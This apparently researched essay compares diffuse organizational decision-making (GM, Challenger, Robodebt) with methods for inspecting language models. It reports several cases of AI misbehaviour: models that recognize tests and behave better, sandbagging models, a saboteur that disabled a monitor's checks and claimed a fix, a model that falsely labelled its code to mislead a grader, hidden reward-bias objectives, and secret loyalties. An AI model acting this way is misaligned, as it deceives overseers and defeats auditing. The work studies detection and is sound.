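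Across 324 simulated situations, the organizations made nine in ten choices on average but left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved. Only 40% of the choices resolved any problems. In organizations with a hierarchy, 86% of the important choices that came up early were made by flight or oversight, which resolve no problems. Important choices are the ones an outsider most wants to understand, and in the model they were the least likely to have solved anything.

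The results follow from rules that the researchers invented. Others later rebuilt the program from its published code and found that it did not identify the three styles correctly, so the percentages are less trustworthy than the general pattern. Other work gives that pattern some support. In a newer version of the model, described in CoMSES's *The Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, people can also pass difficult problems to colleagues, and most decisions still solve no problem. In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi put human subjects in a similar situation, and most followed a strategy consistent with the original model.

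The model fits GM only partly. The stalling problem passed from one committee to another while the company kept making other decisions. But the engineers gave a reason for rejecting the fixes, even though it was based on a mistake.

### Warning signs that become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA decided to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The rings were not designed to sustain any damage, but engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the seal still had a safety margin, and kept flying. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

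The record of each review contains a respectable technical argument, but no document records a decision to fly with seals that did not work as designed. An outsider can see the change only by reading the reviews in order. Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, so a search for rule-breaking would also have missed the change.

Her explanation fits the years before the launch better than the night before it. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the eve of the launch, he and his colleagues advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers objected, and four of the company's executives overruled their engineers. Outsiders know who took part in that decision, what they argued and roughly when it was made.

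### When a majority has no shared reason

Voting can separate a decision from its reasons even when every voter is careful and honest. To keep the table small, suppose only three of the insurer's committee members vote. They agree that the insurer should pay only if the patient still needs the clinic and the policy covers it.

| | Does she need the clinic? | Does the policy cover it? | Should the insurer pay? |
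|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the members vote on the payment, they refuse it by two to one. They must then give the patient a reason in their letter, either that she does not need the clinic or that the policy does not cover it. Two of the three members disagree with each reason.

Voting on each question separately would reverse the result, but it can also produce a decision that every member opposes. If there were a third condition, such as that the clinic filed its request on time, and each member rejected a different condition, every condition would pass by two to one. The insurer would then pay, although all three members think it should refuse.

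Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority rule. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of individual views, and that treat all members alike and all questions alike. None of these can guarantee that a group's answers to linked questions will be consistent.

The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). Five of the nine justices thought the defendant's murder conviction should stand, four because they believed nobody had coerced his confession and one because he believed the coercion had not affected the verdict. But a majority found coercion, and a different majority found that it could have affected the verdict. One of the four justices who saw no coercion accepted the majority's view on that issue, and the court reversed the conviction.

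Because the justices published their opinions, an outsider can work out exactly how this happened. If the insurer's committee recorded only a two-to-one vote, the family would probably assume the majority shared a reason.

### When "nobody decided" is a defence

A company facing lawsuits has an interest in the conclusion that nobody decided anything. GM's board hired Valukas, and the US Department of Justice's *General Motors Company* (2015), the agreement that settled the criminal case, is addressed to him and two colleagues as the company's lawyers. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told him that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges". According to the group's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, he neither interviewed anyone nor collected any documents about the 2001 choice of the weaker switch over a safer design. If so, his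 report can't establish that this choice was made for no reason.

Fortune (2014) quotes Valukas's criticism of DeGiorgio's "deliberate decision" to keep the part number, which misled investigators for years. Valukas found no deliberate cover-up, but GM's later admissions make that finding harder to accept for the last years before the recall. In the US Department of Justice's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, GM admits that it failed to disclose the defect to its regulator and misled consumers. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors* dates the failure from spring 2012 to February 2014. GM officials knew by the start of that period that the defect had caused fatal accidents, according to Courthouse News. So although the committees of 2005 may have drifted, some people at GM knew enough to act by 2012.

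GM had used a similar defence before. In a 1973 memo, one of its engineers, Edward Ivey, estimated what deaths in fuel-tank fires cost the company. He assumed 500 deaths a year at $200,000 each, which came to $2.40 per car. When burned drivers and their families sued, GM argued that the memo was one engineer's own thinking and not company policy. Jennings and Trautman recount that this defence failed in 1998, when a court case revealed a 1981 note in which one of GM's lawyers called Ivey's documents some of the most damaging GM could ever have to produce. The note shows that GM's lawyers understood the memo's importance, but not that managers had relied on it when they decided where to put the fuel tank.

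From 2015, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights for which they had truthfully reported no income. The government claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people this way, without a legal basis.

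A royal commission with power to demand documents and question witnesses found several points at which someone could have stopped the scheme, although it had looked like a clear example of many hands, with two departments, several ministers and thousands of employees taking part. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method did not fit the law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards stated that it would not. In 2018 an outside law firm wrote in a draft that the method was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The commission concluded in 2023 that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies.

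An investigator should therefore be slow to accept that nobody made a particular decision, especially when the claim comes from the organization and the records are incomplete. The claim is more believable when outsiders have searched the records and when the organization failed to act rather than took an action.

### What a company knows when no employee does

JURIST's *GM reaches $900 million settlement of criminal charges over faulty ignition switches* (2015) reports that prosecutors charged no individual employees. American law can hold a company responsible for what its employees do at work, but many offences also require knowledge, which may be spread among several people. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court combines what those people knew and attributes it to the company.

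The best-known case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing one teller several checks, each for less than $10,000. The bank was required to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told jurors that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this instruction let jurors convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court upheld the instruction and the conviction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their employees.

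The law still required the bank to have broken the rule willfully. The jury could find that it had if an employee had acted willfully, or if the bank as an organization had shown "flagrant" indifference to its duties. The jury could therefore combine employees' knowledge more easily than their intent.

Critics such as Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein (1997) argue that the doctrine is much weaker than its reputation suggests, because the courts that cite it usually had evidence of what individuals knew. The bank's case fits their argument, since a former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because the man was "a good customer". However, the jury acquitted the head teller of helping the bank to break the rule. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another federal appeals court refused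 to let the government prove fraud by combining what innocent employees knew.

Under the doctrine, a court could hold that GM knew of a deadly defect in 2005 if some employees knew that the key could slip out of "Run" and others knew that the airbags worked only in that position. But the families of people who died in GM's cars would still not know why nobody connected the two facts.

### The comparison with a neural network

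No single weight in a language model holds the reason for an answer, just as no single GM employee could explain the missing recall. Training resembles the drift at NASA in that it produces the weights through a very large number of small adjustments, none of which a person chose. But a developer can save copies of the model during training and test them to find when a behaviour first appeared.

People in an organization can also influence each other in ways that leave no trace, such as a phone call or a nod. A model's parts affect each other only through its activations, so someone with full access can record everything that went into an answer. They can also change one activation and rerun the rest of the calculation, whereas nobody can rerun a meeting with one thing changed. This is harder when several AI agents share a decision.

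However, people usually understand at least their own part and can describe it in words. GM's engineers told Valukas that they had thought of stalling as an inconvenience, which explained much of what the committees did. A weight or an activation is only a number, and its meaning depends on how the rest of the model uses it.

Some organizational decisions may have no reason behind them. A model's answer always has a complete cause, the calculation that produced it, but that calculation can run to trillions of steps and may have no short, accurate description.

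## Turning activations into something a person can read

Suppose a court lets the family's expert inspect the model behind the insurer's agent. She can examine its billions of weights and record its activations while she reruns the patient's case. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, produces 3,584 numbers for each token after each of its 28 layers. For a file of 2,000 tokens, that is about 200 million numbers, none of which has a label such as "cost target".

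Researchers have several tools for making sense of these numbers.

| Tool | What the researcher supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations sorted into two groups, such as lies and honest answers | A score for one property |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many unsorted activations | A list of active "features" that still need names |
| Attribution graph | One prompt and its answer | A diagram of which features led to which |
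| Activation oracle | An activation and a question | An answer in words |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | A description in words |

### Linear probes and lie detection

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed factor and adds up the results. To build a lie detector, researchers record activations while a model lies and while it answers honestly, then choose the factors so that the total is high for lies and low for honest answers. The calculation takes little enough compute that a company can run it on everything its model writes.

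Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested such a probe on a Llama model in 2025. When they set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests.

Probes did worse on a more varied set of lies. *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. The detectors they tried, including a linear probe, consistently missed some kinds of lies, especially those that nobody could recognize from the transcript alone, which are the ones an outsider would most need a detector for. The probe probably missed them because a probe learns whatever separates the lies from the honest answers in its training examples. If those lies came from telling the model to lie, the probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie.

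### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for, while a sparse autoencoder finds patterns that nobody has to specify in advance. This network learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each activation by adding up a small number of them. People or other models then name each feature by reading the passages where it is most active. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

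Training rewards the network for rebuilding activations accurately from few features, whether or not those features mean anything to a person. Šekrst and Geld (2026) also point out, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that people can use a feature's name to predict when it will be active even if the name describes only something that usually accompanies the real trigger. In the insurer's model, a feature named "expensive patient" might actually respond to old age.

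An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their graph indicated that features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong, the swap would probably not have had this effect.

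Such checks are convincing but take a lot of work. Researchers draw the graph from a substitute model that imitates the original with more readable parts, so some of the graph may apply only to the substitute. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most of those prompts were short, while the insurer's agent reads whole medical files.

### Activation oracles

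An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activation as part of its input and answers questions about the activation. Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answers, and hope it also works on others. The family's expert could ask it whether the agent was considering the cost target.

The question gives the oracle something to guess from, as a leading question does for a witness. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that simply rewording the questions shifted their scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

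### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation without being asked a question about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the method in May 2026. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from this text alone. If it comes close, the text must have carried much of the information in the original.

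The training minimizes a squared-error loss. With h for the original activation, z for the description and AR(z) for the reconstruction, the loss is the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖². That means subtracting the two lists of numbers from each other, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

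FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Training takes place in this order:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would probably be processing at the end of each.
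2. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4.
3. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a new batch.
4. The reconstructor turns each description back into an activation. Training makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely in future.
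5. A small adjustment to the reconstructor reduces its own error, and the process returns to step 3.

Steps 3 to 5 don't reward a description for being true, or even readable. In early experiments without the first two steps, some runs drifted into garbled text while their FVE rose. A penalty for straying too far from the initial writing style helps prevent this. To check whether the two models had developed a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points. The reconstructions became only slightly worse.

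### From a rhyme to faulty training data

Claude Opus 4.6 followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". NLA descriptions from the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether the model was using this plan, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break.

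With a strong enough change, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time and produced some odd endings, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme did not change. The description evidently captured part, but not all, of what the model was using.

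Other cases were closer to what an investigator would want. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

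In another test, a rigged calculation tool returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this, so in both tests other evidence confirmed what the NLA had suggested. An expert could combine the two methods in the same way to find out whether the insurer's agent had ignored its prediction tool.

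### Models that recognize a test

Before releasing a model, companies test it in invented situations. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, as a restaurant might clean its kitchen for an announced inspection. Some models write that they have recognized a test. Meta's Muse Spark named two testing organizations, Apollo and METR, in its reasoning, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognized a web-search test and decrypted the answers.

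Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for cases where the model recognized a test but did not write that down. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each, and had a language model check whether any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the main figures for Opus 4.6.

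| Material | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| A test of whether the model destroys files while coding | 16% |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the file-destruction test, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

Counting a response when any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test makes false alarms more likely. If 1 description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of responses would be counted. But the researchers used the same rule for real conversations, so false alarms cannot explain most of the gap. The method can also miss evaluation awareness. In a scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion, because 50 tokens cover only a small part of a long response.

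Nobody has an independent record of whether the model recognized a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect recognition. More realistic prompts tended to lower the measured awareness. Steering the activations towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measure in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activations track some difference between tests and real use, but doubt that it must be recognition of a test. The activations might instead reflect the prompts' artificial style or format, and the measurements would then change in the same way.

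Linear probes can also measure test awareness with much less compute. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* used them in 2025 to locate it in open-weight models and to increase or decrease it. But the researchers had to decide in advance to look for it, whereas an NLA can reveal it without anyone searching for it.

### Looking for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs in an auditing game, in which investigators look for something researchers have planted in a model. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained partly on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. The investigator, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it found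 the shared motive behind these habits.

Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed an interest in chocolate but not the reason for it. At a 12% success rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 72% chance of producing at least one correct answer, but someone would still have to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

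The result depended on the layer. NLA output for a later layer often included particular biases but not the link to reward models. Investigators who could search the early training documents did better still, because they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. The game involved only one planted motive, whereas benchmarks such as AuditBench cover many hidden behaviours.

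### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulation. One description of the carrot rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The team found that broad claims about a text's subject were right more often than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm important findings by other methods.

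Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. They had a language model compare each claim in the NLAs' descriptions with the text that had produced the activation. It found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims, depending on the NLA. The descriptions were still informative. In another test, a model that saw only the description picked the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

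In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the passage was about somebody's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The measure may also be somewhat too strict, since it could count a correct statement about what the model was about to write as unsupported by the text so far.

Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs by the same method and found that unsupported claims and poor writing increased as reconstruction improved. Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Neither result suggests that more of the same training would solve the problem.

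### Identifying an activation without explaining it

An investigator can catch an invented quotation by checking the transcript, but a claim about the model's reasons is much harder to check. Šekrst and Geld argue that the training does not reward such claims for being right. They imagine a description in which the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from those words alone. The description might therefore score just as well if the claim about bad news were replaced with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class.

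An NLA might describe the agent as refusing an elderly patient's stay because of the cost target or because of weak medical evidence. The difference could decide whether the family wins or loses, but the two descriptions share most of their words and could lead to nearly the same reconstruction.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. It changed single claims in the NLA's descriptions, such as "trademark" to "copyright", and measured how much each change increased the angle between the reconstruction and the original activation.

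| Text that the reconstructor received | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| The original description with one false claim | 0.06 degrees |
| The original description, lightly reworded | 1.78 degrees |
| A description of a different activation | 23.86 degrees |

The original description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against versions with one false claim, it won 60.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With only 35 conversations in this part of the test, the difference could be due to chance.

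Changing one word in a long description should not move the reconstruction far, so the small angle is unsurprising. The 60.2% matters more, because it means reconstruction error barely indicated which version was true. But the comparison assumes that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from Anthropic's NLA for the same model lacked support. Some of Denamganaï's comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50%. The experiment also covered only claims that can be checked against the transcript, so reconstruction error might be a better or worse guide to the truth of claims about a model's plans or intentions.

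A case from the testing of Claude Mythos Preview shows where the uncertainty matters. The model's instructions prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The NLA described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. The code was enough to show that the line was false, but the motive came from the NLA, and reconstruction does not verify it. An intervention like the swap of Texas for California would be better evidence, but to run one, researchers need to know what change in behaviour to expect.

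### Attempts to improve the descriptions

Lek and colleagues also proposed a different training method, Flow-NLA. Its reconstructor estimates the whole range of activations that would fit a description, while the usual reconstructor produces a single estimate. For the open-weight model Gemma-3-12B, 60.8% of claims were unsupported with Flow-NLA, compared with 77.8% with their version of the usual method. The descriptions from both methods were about equally informative.

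In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reported several changes to an NLA for Qwen3-8B:

- The verbalizer received activations from 28 layers instead of one, which helped it to report information that was clearer in earlier layers.
- It also received a blend of activations from earlier in the text.
- In a short final phase of training, a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate. When the researchers used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

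Together, these changes improved the results on most of their tests. An ordinary NLA writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. To reduce the computation, Bazzani and Mossing trained another version to describe the average of up to 256 activations. Averaging made it easier to notice that a model had made something up, as long as the invention ran through the whole passage, but harder to find a secret word that appeared mainly at the start of a response.

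Neither the new inputs nor longer training improved results on a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. This kind of influence is often missing from a model's written reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. An expert can find that out by rerunning the model without the hint. On two other tests, performance fell as training continued, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

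### The review of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic uses interpretability tools to examine its models before release. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. People investigating a company seldom get this kind of evidence about what someone recognized while acting, but the evidence about the model is only as reliable as the tools' readings.

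The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes a more systematic review. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge model then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

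The 43% comes from different situations than the 26% for SWE-bench Verified and counts only cases with an effect on a choice, so the two figures are not comparable. The 43% also does not measure how often the model treats real work as a test.

On the forum LessWrong, cheema criticizes the card for confusing wording and incomplete results, which leave it unclear how common evaluation awareness was. The card also gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that recognizes a test might decide against deleting a file, or it might only word its answer more carefully. Without knowing which, readers cannot tell how much safer the model looked in the audit because of this awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believes.

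Outsiders cannot repeat the review without access to the model's activations, but they can measure some effects of evaluation awareness from behaviour alone. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is relevant to the system card because, as *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

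The post calls its findings very tentative, and telling a model it is being tested may affect it differently from letting it notice on its own. Still, the figures show why the missing estimate matters. Suppose a model cheated 34% of the time in ordinary use and 7% of the time when it recognized a test, and that it recognized 43% of the tests in an audit. The audit would then find cheating in about 22% of cases, roughly a third less than the rate in ordinary use.

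## Whether inspection finds hidden behaviour

Suppose the family's expert inspects the insurer's agent with every available tool and finds no sign that it favours cheap decisions. Either the agent has no such habit or she missed it. To judge how far to trust her result, a court would need to know how often her methods find a hidden habit when there is one. Nobody can measure that rate on ordinary models, because nobody has a complete list of their hidden habits.

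### Planting the answer

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and a second team investigates the model without knowing what the first team did. The second team's findings can then be checked against the first team's notes.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, and researchers later used the same objective to test NLAs. Three of the four human teams found the objective. Unusual prompts sometimes helped. When researchers had the model continue a third-person account of an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of its continuations revealed something about the biases.

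In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) easily removed that weakness. They built a similar model from Llama and trained it to resist questioning, after which the third-person method almost never worked. However, they found a sparse autoencoder feature that became active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the training documents about the biases. They didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether an investigator would have understood what the feature meant.

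People can play a particular game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* so gave the 2025 game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent won 13% of the time and often stuck with its first idea. Many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings won 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning.

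Searching training data is closer to reading a company's files than to inspecting a model. In this game, the training data included documents that described the secret. The family's expert would seldom get the training data, and if the agent had picked up its habit by accident, there might be no document that described it.

### Telling guilty models from innocent ones

An auditing game can measure false alarms only if some of the models are innocent, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for instance to seem less dangerous. Two of the five models in the main game sandbagged unless the prompt contained a secret cue. The other three did their best, but the researchers gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion.

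After 160 hours, the investigators had judged one model out of five correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and were confident that only one model, Cedar, was fit for release. Cedar was in fact sandbagging, and because it had learned to imitate a weaker model, its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. A linear probe for deception was more informative than reading transcripts, but double negatives also set it off, and the investigators did not trust it enough to rely on it.

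The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. But the training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. A developer may therefore be able to remove sandbagging without learning whether there was any. The investigators exposed Cedar with this training, but only two of their five verdicts were correct, partly because they ran out of time. One team and five models are too few to estimate how often such investigations fail.

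Anthropic's staff did much better in an easier game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of these models disabled the monitor's checks and reported it fixed. A researcher working with an automated auditor had two hours to tell the three saboteurs from two benign models, and judged all five correctly.

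The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were easy to miss among many others that were merely strange. The researcher found the incriminating ones by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

### Thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on a larger scale. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations, others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

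The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had an extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was correct.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and text completion, writing its own prompts | About 35% |
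| Chat and reports from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering of the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion means giving the model plain text to continue, outside the usual chat format. A model that has learned not to reveal its behaviour in conversation may still continue a document that describes that behaviour. Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents, for which the success rate exceeded 80%.

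Text completion is a black-box method, since it requires only sending a model text and reading its output. White-box methods, which inspect or change activations, gave mixed results. With the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference on those that had learned from conversations. After the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. An outsider who doesn't know how a model acquired a behaviour therefore can't tell in advance which tool will help.

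Even the best rate leaves a good deal of doubt. Suppose 30% of models had a hidden behaviour, and an investigator found it 58% of the time and never raised a false alarm. The probability that a model with a clean result still had a hidden behaviour would be

0.3 × 0.42 / (0.3 × 0.42 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15.

The inspection would only halve the suspicion. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better, but allowing ten guesses is generous, because an outsider would still have to work out which one was right.

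### Clues that the investigator misses

Some tools in *AuditBench* produced good clues that did not lead to a correct answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating. In another case, reports from an automated audit described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

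In two thirds of the runs where the investigator could write its own text completions, it never tried one. Other tools distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions to misconduct they had not been trained in, and the investigator wasted time on these.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tool reveals a useful clue 80% of the time, and the investigator examines half of these clues and draws the right conclusion from half of those it examines. It then succeeds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. A tool that always revealed a useful clue would raise that only to 25%. General Motors had a similar problem when its engineers knew that cars were stalling but did not connect this with the airbags.

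A good clue can still make an investigator much more likely to find hidden behaviour. One model was biased against regulating AI. An investigator with chat alone discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts, compared with 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle.

### Knowing what to look for

An investigator who already suspects something specific is more likely to find hidden behaviour, though sometimes only slightly. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen models of three sizes to serve a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved normally. They gave this encouragement in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians.

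None of the five questioning techniques exposed the loyalty when the auditor did not know whom the model favoured, even if the auditor knew which kind of conversation triggered it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the success rate ranged from zero to 17%, depending on the technique and the model. Each rate comes from only 30 attempts, so 17% means five successes. An outsider would probably have to learn the name another way, such as by finding out who paid for the model.

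Inspecting the training data again revealed more. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate samples of the data for concerning content. The model's ratings identified planted conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms than when the share was higher. An outsider could run this check only if the developer shared the data.

That study did not try white-box methods. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) used them to test for bias in simulated decisions about court cases, credit, college admissions and medical diagnoses. A black-box test for gender bias changes words such as "he" and "she" and checks whether the decision changes. A model can pass this test and still respond to indirect signs of gender, such as an occupation.

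The white-box test removes explicit signs of gender from the file and then changes the activations directly:

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

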